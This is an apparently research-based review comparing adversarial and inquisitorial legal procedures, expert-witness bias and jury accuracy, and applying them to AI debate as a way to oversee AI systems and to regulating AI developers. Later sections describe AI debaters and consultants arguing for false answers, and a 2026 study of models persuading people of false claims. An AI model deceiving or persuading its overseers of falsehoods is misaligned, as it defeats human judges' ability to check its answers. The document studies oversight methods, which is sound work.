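Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested Fuller's argument in 1972, in an experiment that Damaška describes in detail. College students acted as judges in a case about a tavern fight and decided whether a man who used force against an attacker had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was justified and half that it was not. In the adversarial version, one student read out the prosecution's statements and another read the defence's. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all fifty, still in two groups. The researchers had led half of the judges to expect that the defendant was guilty.

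Judges who expected guilt convicted significantly more often in the version where one person read everything. The gap between the two versions was widest partway through, when these judges had heard only the incriminating statements. Judges who did not expect guilt showed no significant difference between the versions.

Damaška accepted the result but thought it revealed little about adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. The student judges never had to decide whether to believe a witness, because the researchers gave them every statement as a fact. The judges sat passively in both versions, although the main feature of inquisitorial procedure is that the judge asks questions. The experiment also had no correct verdict to check theirs against, so the biased judges who convicted may have been right. In Damaška's view, the experiment showed only that in a close case, two people summing up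 agreed facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one person does.

He proposed a more direct test. Researchers would film a staged crime, list every fact visible in the film, and ask people who had watched it to act as witnesses. Some judges would question the witnesses themselves, and others would listen while lawyers did. The researchers would then check each judge's findings against the film. Experiments on AI debate generally use the same basic method, asking questions whose answers the researchers already know.

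### Testing whether partisans search harder

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers rather than the judge. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a similar case, in which a man called Adams stabbed a friend who had knocked him down. The students could buy facts on five occasions, and each additional fact cost more than the last, much as obscure facts do in a real investigation.

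Half of the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The others were neutral. Their instructions were to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought were favourable.

Partisan attorneys searched harder than neutral ones only when the evidence was against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, they bought about 26 facts on average, while neutral attorneys bought about 20. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral attorneys stopped once they were confident about what had happened, while partisans stopped once they thought they had enough to win. These findings give only limited support to Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for paying advocates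 by result.

The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Neutral attorneys passed on almost the same mix they had found, while partisans left out nearly everything unfavourable. The researchers combined the students' choices in pairs to see what a judge would have received from both attorneys. In the table, the first number in each split is the percentage of facts favouring the partisan. Where both attorneys had the same role, it is the percentage favouring the side with less support.

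| Attorneys | Evidence they found | Evidence they presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

Two partisans made the weaker side look stronger than it did in the evidence they had found. This reduces the effect of bad luck if that evidence was unrepresentative by chance, but makes the case look closer than it is if the evidence was representative. About the same number of different facts was presented under every arrangement, so the contest changed the mix of evidence but not the amount. Because no judge decided the case, the experiment cannot show which mix would have led to better verdicts.

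Ordinary regulatory review is most like the pairs with one partisan, because a developer argues for approval and the official is supposed to be neutral. These pairs tilted the evidence towards the partisan whether that side's case was strong or weak. Lind and colleagues thought the arrangement suited cases where public policy deliberately favours one side, as it may favour a criminal defendant. The comparison with regulation is loose, but the tilt may be greater in regulation, because the experiment's attorneys could all buy facts from the same supply, while a developer starts out knowing far more than the official.

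Partisans may also misjudge the evidence. In the 1973 experiment, those who faced another partisan passed on slightly more unfavourable facts than those who faced a neutral attorney. Lind and colleagues suspected that the stronger competition had led them to mistake bad facts for good ones. In *The Adversarial Mindset* (2020), Simon, Ahn and colleagues argue that competition gives people a self-serving view of a dispute. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) suggests that an adversarial role similarly skews how legal actors interpret evidence, as well as how they present it. An opponent with a distorted view of the case may attack sound evidence and miss the real flaw.

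A substantial number of defence attorneys never opened the evidence that prosecutors shared with them, according to an analysis of felony cases in four Texas counties between 2018 and 2020, summarised in National Affairs. The analysis used records from the digital platforms where prosecutors share evidence with the defence.

### Private and correlated information

In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek published an experiment that reproduced the real difference between the procedures more closely. One participant, the referee, decided between two parties. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled which facts came out, and the referee did nothing until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the fact-finding, and the parties were only witnesses. The researchers called the party who deserved to win "Mr. Right" and the one who deserved to lose "Mr. Wrong".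 Mr. Wrong knew something that would discredit his case.

Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, explain that the result depended on what Mr. Right knew:

- With **private information**, only Mr. Wrong knew about the discrediting fact. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions.
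- With **correlated information**, Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding. The adversarial procedure then did better on both counts.

Suppose a builder secretly used cheap steel in a house, and the owner sues over cracks in the walls. If the owner knows nothing about the steel, the information is private. The owner has no better idea than the judge what to ask, so letting the owner ask the questions achieves little. If the owner once saw a delivery note from a supplier of cheap steel, the information is correlated. The owner then knows to ask the builder about the steel, while a judge who never saw the note may not think to.

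*Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (Block and Parker, 2004) used part of the same data to see how referees decided when the hidden fact stayed hidden. Inquisitorial referees were more accurate than adversarial ones. Shin's model of arbitration had predicted the opposite, because adversarial referees could learn something from a well-informed party's failure to offer proof. The working paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), reports that the referees did not reason as Shin had assumed. Adversarial referees were also more inclined to split the money equally.

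This weakens one of the main theoretical arguments for a contest. Even if the mathematics is correct, the argument depends on the judge knowing what a party's silence implies and acting on it. A regulator could reduce the problem by stating in advance that a developer who offers no evidence on a risk loses on that point.

### Perceived truth and perceived justice

Some people defend party control less for its accuracy than for the rights it protects. The legal ethicist Monroe Freedman says an essential function of the adversary system is to maintain a free society in which individual human rights are central. Similarly, Thibaut and Walker in 1978 associated inquisitorial procedure with the pursuit of truth and adversarial procedure with the pursuit of justice.

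In one study in Sevier (2014), *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, people thought that the adversarial system produced more justice than truth, and that the inquisitorial system produced more truth than justice. They also thought that the adversarial system produced more justice than the inquisitorial system, but less truth. In another of the paper's studies, the outcome of a dispute strongly affected how much truth and justice people saw in the adversarial system, but did not affect their view of the inquisitorial system.

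Sevier measured opinions, not accuracy, but opinions matter to a regulator who wants the losing side to accept a decision. If the same pattern held in regulation, a developer that lost an adversarial contest might lose faith in the procedure, while one that lost after an official inquiry might not.

### Unequal lawyers and unequal budgets

Gathering evidence costs money, and in adversarial procedure the parties pay most of it. In Demougin and Deffains's model, a party's wealth therefore limits how much it investigates. The size of this effect in real trials is hard to measure because clients and lawyers choose each other, so a successful lawyer may be skilled or may take easier cases.

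Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by studying 3,157 murder defendants charged in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005. From April 1993, the court there assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to a public defenders' organisation, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. A defendant's place in the queue was unrelated to the strength of the case, so the assignment was in effect random.

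Many defendants changed lawyers after the first assignment, often because the public defenders had a conflict of interest. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment. Of those assigned to public defenders, 19.5% received life sentences, compared with 26.2% of those assigned to appointed lawyers, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. But being assigned a public defender raised the chance of having one at a later hearing by only about 44 percentage points. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an estimated reduction of about 15 percentage points in the chance of a life sentence for defendants whose representation depended on the assignment.

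After adjusting for differences between the defendants and their cases, Anderson and Heaton estimated that public defenders:

- reduced the chance of a life sentence by 62%;
- reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%; and
- reduced the expected time in prison by 24%.

They had no significant effect on whether a defendant was found guilty of at least one charge. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton think many avoided a murder conviction by pleading guilty to a lesser charge. An ordinary statistical comparison that ignored the random assignment showed no effect on murder convictions and a much smaller effect on life sentences.

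Anderson and Heaton also interviewed twenty judges and lawyers, whose answers suggested that appointed lawyers prepared less than public defenders. The court paid appointed lawyers $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, however many hours they worked. They could earn up to $400 more for each day in court, so they had a financial reason to go to trial but not to prepare for it. Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs with help from investigators, and could hire experts without asking a judge for the money. Appointed lawyers also depended on judges for future work, and some judges wanted cases to move quickly.

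The results show that representation can change a sentence by years. Anderson and Heaton could not tell which lawyers led to more accurate verdicts, because they had no independent way of knowing who was guilty of murder. They also could not calculate what a public defender cost per case, so some of the advantage may have come from greater spending. Anderson had worked for the public defenders' organisation until 2004.

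Party control can also be wasteful when both sides have money to spend. Guerra and colleagues had 234 students in Lausanne play doctors and patients in malpractice disputes worth 100 units of experimental money. The doctor first chose whether to pay for careful treatment. If the case went to court, each side decided how much to spend on winning. A computer played the judge and favored the side that deserved to win, which was the doctor if the treatment had been careful and the patient if not. To win, the other side had to outspend the favored side by 20 units in the adversarial version and by 70 in the inquisitorial version.

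In games where the players could not settle out of court, each side spent an average of 53.1 units in the adversarial version and 40.6 in the inquisitorial version. Two adversarial opponents therefore spent about 106 units together in a dispute over 100 units. In games that allowed a settlement, players who failed to reach one spent even more in court, averaging 74.6 units each in the adversarial version and 50.9 in the inquisitorial version. But the adversarial version led to more settlements, in 51% of cases compared with 43.5%.

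The deserving side won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this is weak evidence about how well real judges find the truth, because the researchers gave the judge perfect knowledge of who deserved to win and gave that knowledge more weight in the inquisitorial version. The spending figures are more informative, although they also come from a game in which money was the only way to influence the judge.

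AI may not make such contests cheaper. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that when both sides become more productive, each has to do more work to get the same result. In AI debate, a developer can prevent this escalation by giving both copies of a model the same computing budget and limiting the number of statements they can make. A large AI company and a small outside critic would not be evenly matched unless the rules limited the company's spending or provided funding for the critic's work.

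### What the two sides would know in a contest over AI

Block and his co-authors studied people, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Two copies of one model learned the same things in training. If one defends a false answer in chemistry, the other may well have at least a clue about what is wrong with it. This resembles the case of correlated information, in which letting the parties control the evidence worked better.

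The resemblance is weaker if one copy has seen something the other has not. Suppose a copy has spent a week on a research project and then defends its results against a copy that has read only the final report. The defender may know about a failed test that the report leaves out. Giving the opponent the full record of the work would let both sides examine this information. Letting each agent read the other's internal computations, as Irving and colleagues suggest, might have a similar effect.

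A dispute between a developer and a regulator is closer to the case where one side holds private information. The developer knows how it trained the system, which tests it ran and which results worried its staff. A regulator, or an outside critic working from the developer's published account, may not know that a troubling result exists. If the 2000 findings carry over, questioning controlled by an official would work better here than a contest between the two sides. A contest would work better once the critic knew enough to suspect what was missing, so how useful an opposing critic is may depend on the regulator's power to obtain information.

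American civil courts try to deal with private information through discovery, which lets each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Curl and colleagues explain that the side holding the documents knows what is in them and wants to share as little information that helps the other side as possible. It can also hand over too much, so that the important pages are hard to find. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced more than a thousand pages in discovery for every page shown at trial. An AI critic could read such a collection quickly, but a developer could just as easily use AI to enlarge it.

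## How well jurors judge opposing experts

A contest over evidence is useful only if whoever judges it can tell which side is right. In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand asked how a jury could choose between two experts who both rely on experience that no juror has. Jurors need experts because they cannot answer the question themselves, and for the same reason they seem unable to tell which expert is right. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews research on this problem and notes that judges face it too. One American judge, quoted in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, described judges as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

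### Choosing between experts without being one

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that a non-expert's choice between opposing experts is often arbitrary, even when it happens to be right. Non-experts can try to work through the science, check the argument for logical faults, watch how each expert behaves, or compare credentials. But working through the science requires knowledge they lack, and a wrong argument may have no fault that an outsider can see. Confident behaviour can be rehearsed, and opposing experts often have equally good credentials. He proposed giving such decisions to people who have both legal authority and scientific training. That would remove the lay judge, and it would not help where no human has the necessary knowledge.

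Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts is more credible, and is more hopeful. Goldman allows five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives and how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each side;
- what people who can assess expertise think of each expert, including the credentials they have awarded;
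- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's track record.

Most of these cues are indirect, because they concern the expert rather than the question. Even the arguments can serve as an indirect cue, since a layperson who cannot check a premise may still notice that one expert has answered every objection and the other has not. Goldman recognised that this might reflect debating skill more than knowledge. A track record is sometimes easier to judge. A person who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse occurs on the predicted day.

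Goldman argued that counting experts can mislead, because if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, but accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues for giving up the search for a way for novices to judge between experts.

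When two copies of one AI model debate, most of Goldman's cues don't help the judge choose between them. The copies have the same training and general track record, and their interests in winning are equal and opposite. Agreement from a hundred more copies would add little evidence, for much the same reason that agreement from the guru's followers adds little. The judge has to rely almost entirely on the arguments, which Brewer thought a non-expert was least able to assess.

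### Discrimination and threshold

Whether an opposing expert helps is partly a question of what counts as help. A judge deciding whether to believe a claim can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Judge accepts the claim | Judge rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Correct | Mistake: loses a true claim |
| **Claim is false** | Mistake: believes a false claim | Correct |

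Discrimination is how well the judge tells true claims from false ones. The threshold is how much evidence the judge demands before accepting any claim. An opposing expert could improve the judge's discrimination or merely raise the threshold.

Suppose a judge hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones. An opponent might then change the judge's decisions in either of these ways:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct decisions |
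|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 70 | 50 | 60% |
| Opponent raises the threshold | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Opponent improves discrimination | 70 | 30 | 70% |

In both cases the judge believes 20 fewer false claims, so an experiment that uses only false claims cannot distinguish the two effects. It also has to include true claims, to test whether the judge has started rejecting those.

If releasing a dangerous AI system is much worse than delaying a safe one, a regulator may want a higher threshold for approval, even though it would reject more safe systems as well as more dangerous ones. But the regulator could raise the threshold by demanding stronger evidence, without paying anyone to argue against the developer. The case for an opponent therefore depends mainly on whether it helps the regulator tell dangerous systems from safe ones.

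### Experts paid for right and wrong answers

The legal experiments closest to AI debate are in Boudreau and McCubbins's *Nothing But the Truth* (2008). They asked 324 students to solve problems from the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers and a time limit of 60 seconds. Students gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for a blank.

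Some students worked alone. Others first heard from two "experts", fellow students whom the researchers picked at random and showed the correct answer. One expert gained 50 cents for each student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other's pay was the reverse. With the usual 11 students answering, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The students knew that one expert wanted them to succeed and the other wanted them to fail, but not which was which. In the basic version, each expert could say only "a" or "b", and either could lie.

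Boudreau and McCubbins then varied the rules. In some versions an expert paid a fixed penalty for lying. In others the researchers checked the experts' statements, either every time or half the time, and replaced any false answer with the true one before the students saw it. Sometimes an expert caught lying this way also lost $1 or $2. In another version the experts could give reasons and reply to each other, taking up to three turns each, and the students read the transcript.

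This table shows how much each arrangement changed the chance of a correct answer, compared with working alone:

| Arrangement | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two experts, answers only | +14 |
| $1 penalty for lying | +51 |
| $5 penalty for lying | +50 |
| $15 penalty for lying | +56 |
| Check half the time, no penalty | +23 |
| Check half the time, $1 penalty if caught | +46 |
| Experts exchange reasons at no cost | +44 |

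Boudreau and McCubbins have weak evidence for their conclusion that competition by itself improved decisions. The 14-point gain was of borderline statistical significance, and students who heard the experts did not earn significantly more than those who worked alone. The benefit came from problems where both experts told the truth, which made students 37 points more likely to answer correctly. Once the researchers accounted for these cases, hearing two experts brought no significant improvement. Students apparently assumed that two opponents who agreed must be right, which was a good rule because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

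The students therefore learned mainly from the experts' agreement. Irving and colleagues' original game also allows agreement, but experiments that assign the debaters opposite answers rule it out.

Penalties worked mostly by making the experts honest. With a $15 penalty, experts always did better by telling the truth, because one who lied and fooled everyone still lost $9.50, while one who told the truth could lose at most $5.50. A $1 penalty worked about as well, even though it left plenty of room to profit from a lie. Checks without a penalty did not significantly increase honesty. These results are encouraging for small penalties, but they depend on researchers who knew every answer and detected every lie that the rules required them to punish, and a regulator who could do that would have little need for a debate.

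The version with reasons is more relevant to AI debate, because only the experts had to know the truth. The experts were no more honest in this version. One always told the truth and the other always lied, so the students always heard conflicting answers. They still did much better than students working alone. They also did better than students who heard answers without reasons, although the difference in earnings was not statistically significant in one of the two analyses.

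Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, went back to the same experiments to see who had benefited and on which problems. They divided the students by their own SAT scores in mathematics. The higher group had 680 or more, and the lower group had between 450 and 660. They called a problem difficult if fewer than half of the students working alone solved it. The table gives estimated earnings per problem, in cents:

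| Arrangement | Lower scorers | Higher scorers | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two experts, answers only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Experts exchange reasons at no cost | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Check half the time, no penalty | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |

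The figures come from a statistical model, which is why one of them exceeds the 50 cents that a student could actually earn.

Hearing two experts did not help the lower scorers catch up. When the experts disagreed, a student had to work out who was lying, and the obvious way was to solve the problem, which higher scorers could do more often. Penalties made this unnecessary because students could simply believe the experts. The experts' reasons also narrowed the gap until it was no longer significant, probably because it is easier to spot a bad step in someone else's solution than to find the solution.

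On difficult problems, though, students who read the experts' reasons earned 12 cents, about the same as the 13 cents earned by those who heard only answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too hard to follow, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. This is discouraging for AI debate, which is meant for difficult questions. However, the experts were students with three short turns and their readers had one minute, so the experiment does not show what better explanations and more time would achieve.

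The lowest figure in the table suggests that spot checks alone may not be enough. On difficult problems, students did worse when the researchers checked half the statements without any penalty than when they had no experts at all.

### Opposing experts in mock trials

Psychologists have studied more realistic cases using mock jurors, who read or watch an invented trial and give a verdict. Much of this work tests the US Supreme Court's assumption in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) that if a judge let weak science into a trial, cross-examination and opposing evidence would help the jury recognise it.

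In a 2008 study, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera gave members of the public a written summary of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence. The research behind the testimony was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Some participants read only this expert's evidence, while others also read evidence from an opposing expert for the prosecution. In one version, the opposing expert addressed the first expert's methods.

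Hearing an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed, and they convicted more often. It made no difference whether the opposing expert discussed the research methods. Hans points out that jurors did notice some difference in quality between the sound and flawed research. The opposing expert did not make them any better at noticing it.

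Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, attributes the scepticism to two assumptions that jurors seem to make when they see opposing experts: that experts say what their clients pay them to say, and that scientists must disagree about the subject. Neither assumption depends on what the opposing expert says, so a developer with sound evidence could lose credibility merely because an opposing expert appeared.

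Cross-examination has also done little to help jurors judge expert evidence. In 1999 Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert gave mock jurors a workplace harassment case in which an expert relied on a study. They varied how well the study measured what it claimed to measure, and found that cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to the difference. In 2019 Chorn and Kovera tested cross-examination again, with 192 mock jurors and an expert who had given a child an intelligence test. In some versions the expert admitted under cross-examination that the test could be invalid because the tester had expected a particular result. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?*, even this admission did not help jurors judge the test's quality. Chorn and Kovera also found that judges' decisions to admit the expert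 did not depend on the test's quality, which matters if a generalist official is to judge an AI debate.

*Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (Eastwood and Caldwell, 2015) describes an experiment in which an opposing expert was more useful. The 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault case in which a prosecution expert overstated what a hair comparison could prove. Testimony from a defence expert who explained the method's limits led to more not-guilty verdicts. Instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts.

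This result and Levett and Kovera's could have the same cause, although they look like opposites. In each experiment, the second expert may simply have reduced the first expert's influence. That would explain why convictions rose in Levett and Kovera's experiment, where the first expert supported the defence, and acquittals rose in Eastwood and Caldwell's, where the first expert supported the prosecution. Eastwood and Caldwell's jurors reached better verdicts because the testimony that lost influence was invalid. Their published summary describes only invalid testimony, so it cannot show whether the defence expert would have reduced the influence of a sound hair comparison just as much.

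What the opposing expert says sometimes affects jurors' judgments. Hans describes a 2021 experiment in which a defence expert neutralised fingerprint evidence by saying either that the print was too poor to support a conclusion or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who spoke more generally about methods and error rates was less effective. In a 2024 experiment, however, a defence expert reduced the influence of a firearms examiner by describing research on the limits of such examinations.

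In two other experiments, challenges to an expert helped jurors tell sound evidence from flawed evidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that an informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise when a study had no control group, a comparison group that doesn't receive the treatment. An opposing expert also helped when using a visual demonstration to show jurors how each flaw undermined the conclusion. A missing control group is fairly easy to understand once someone points it out. An opponent in AI oversight may likewise help more by demonstrating one specific failure than by criticising the developer's methods in general.

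### The accuracy of real verdicts

Mock jurors usually decide alone, after a short trial with nothing at stake. Real juries discuss the evidence, but researchers seldom know the correct verdict, so they often ask the judge in each trial what verdict he or she would have given. Hans reports that in a classic American study by Kalven and Zeisel, judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal cases and 78% of civil cases.

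In 2007 the statistician Bruce Spencer showed how to estimate the accuracy of verdicts from such figures without assuming that the judge is always right. If judge and jury are each correct 87% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in 75.7% of cases and both wrong in 1.7%, so they will agree in about 77%, close to Kalven and Zeisel's figure. Spencer applied similar reasoning to a later set of American criminal cases and estimated that the juries were right in no more than 87% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because judge and jury hear the same evidence and may make the same mistake.

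When judge and jury disagree in criminal cases, the jury is usually the one that acquits. This suggests that juries demand more evidence than judges do before convicting, which may have nothing to do with how well they understand the case. In civil cases the disagreements are more evenly balanced.

Judges and juries disagree about as often in complex trials as in simple ones. Hans takes this as a sign that they don't disagree mainly because juries fail to understand the evidence. That is reasonable, but the similar rates don't show that verdicts in complex trials are accurate, because judges may misunderstand the science as often as jurors do, and in the same direction.

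Other research shows that jurors at least try to engage with the science. Arizona lets jurors question witnesses, and in 50 civil trials there, they asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about what caused the harm. In an experiment on DNA evidence, jurors with less formal education understood the science better after discussing it with the other jurors. Those who had a checklist to guide their decision, or a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, also did better.

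Richard Lempert reviewed thirteen complex trials and considered eleven of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. One of the two exceptions involved several workers with asbestosis, a lung disease. The plaintiffs' expert said that the disease gets progressively worse, and the jury awarded damages on the assumption that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence called no witness to say so. The jury went wrong because it lacked this information, which the jurors could not have supplied by reasoning better.

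### Experts who favour the side that hired them

Jurors have some reason to suspect that experts tend to agree with their clients. Judiciary NI's *Macfadyen Lecture 2024* (2024) recalls Langbein's 1985 remark that American trial lawyers called expert witnesses "saxophones" because the lawyer plays the tune. It is hard to tell from real cases whether payment changes an expert's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that the psychologist Daniel Murrie used an elaborate deception to get around this problem.

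Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sexual offenders were, and told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*). The experts attended a two-day workshop, then returned weeks later to meet a real lawyer and score offenders' files (Association for Psychological Science, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*). Every expert received the same four files.

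Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference for any one offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the average prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. Not every expert showed the bias. It was stronger on a psychopathy checklist than on a more structured test that leaves less to the expert's judgment, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*.

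The experts were poor at recognising the bias in themselves. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when Murrie asked who was most vulnerable to it, older experts named younger ones and newcomers named the experienced. A sincere but false opinion may be harder to expose than a lie, because the expert has nothing to hide under questioning. Safety evaluators paid by an AI company could develop the same bias, particularly on tests without a fixed scoring rule.

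### Neutral, blinded and concurrent experts

Courts can avoid this bias by appointing an expert themselves, as German civil courts normally do. *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts* (Lambert and Oytana, 2019) models a judge and a neutral expert who can both work to find the truth. Each has less reason to make an effort if the other will do the work. In this model, judges generally put in too little effort and may appoint experts too often, which raises costs and delays other cases. The paper suggests limiting appointments according to the complexity of the case. Its result is theoretical and does not measure whether neutral experts make verdicts more accurate. A neutral expert may also be wrong, with nobody present to point it out.

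Another remedy keeps the parties' experts but has an intermediary choose and pay them, so that they give their opinions without knowing which side asked. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a medical malpractice trial with two medical experts, one of whom was blinded in this way in some versions. Jurors found blinded experts more credible. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for the side that called them, and changed the damages by more than $100,000.

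Without a blinded expert, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Doubling the odds would raise that to about 63%, and halving them would lower it to about 30%. The researchers had written the case so that the doctor was negligent, so a blinded expert for the doctor led jurors away from the right answer. The experiment shows that blinding makes experts more persuasive, but it will make verdicts more accurate only if it also makes the experts' opinions more accurate. Murrie's findings give some reason to expect this, at least for the part of the bias that comes from knowing the client. A party could still ask for several blinded opinions and use only the one it liked, unless the rules required it to disclose them all.

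Some courts in Australia and Canada instead question the experts together, a practice called concurrent testimony or "hot tubbing". As Kovera explains, each side hires its own expert, but the two meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At trial they testify together, only on the points they dispute. They question each other, then answer questions from the judge and the lawyers. When Kovera described the work, her laboratory had collected data on whether the practice reduces bias and improves jurors' decisions, but had not finished analysing it.

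The joint report shows the judge where experts with opposite interests agree, and Boudreau and McCubbins's students used that kind of cue well. It also narrows the dispute before the judge hears it, so a lay judge has less to follow. But the experts can agree on something false if they share a blind spot, as two copies of one AI model may.

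## How well weaker judges do with AI debaters

Irving and Askell (2019) suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate amplifies a judge's existing ability, so it may help judges above some minimum level of ability and make weaker judges worse. A strong judge can follow an argument that he or she could not have produced, and will correct a bias once a debater points it out. A weak judge may accept anything that reinforces the bias, so the debater who exploits it best will win.

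Irving and Askell called this only an intuition. The minimum might vary so much between questions that even good judges would often fall short, and they did not know whether most people were above or below it. They wanted experiments to find out. They said a fair experiment needs a known right answer, a plausible wrong answer, some facts the judge can check, and debaters who know more than the judge. It must also prevent human liars from giving themselves away in ways that an AI system would not. In the game with the hidden photograph, for example, a judge could ask each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is much easier for the honest player.

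### What researchers compare debate with

A judge who is right after a debate may have known the answer beforehand. Researchers therefore compare debate with the judge working alone, and usually also with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn only to sound truthful. The consultant has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer, and the judge does not know which answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy.

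Consultancy resembles a trial where only one side appears, and that side is wrong half the time, more than it resembles inquisitorial procedure. It is a little like inquisitorial procedure because the judge asks the questions and there are no opposing parties. But an inquisitorial judge directs the whole investigation, while a judge in consultancy sees only what a partisan chooses to reveal. If debate beats consultancy, then two partisans were better than one, but they may still be worse than a neutral investigator.

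Forcing the consultant to lie half the time also makes consultancy a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a similar setup and found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it.

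A single adviser can also mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure of the answer, the models were equally persuasive for both. The models were relatively less persuasive when arguing for false claims only with people who were already confident of the truth.

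### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The first clear successes for debate came from reading comprehension tests in which the debaters had read a science fiction story and the judge had not. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of a university debating team, and also tried the AI model GPT-4 as a debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters throughout, with both human and AI judges, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

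| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues examined judges' mistakes to see why an opponent helped. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and an opponent could have supplied it. In the debates that judges got wrong, by contrast, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. In a quarter of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

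Debate between GPT-4 debaters did not help judges in 2023, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Khan and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 and had it choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts. They found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference, although Irving's informal session on quantum computing had suggested it might.

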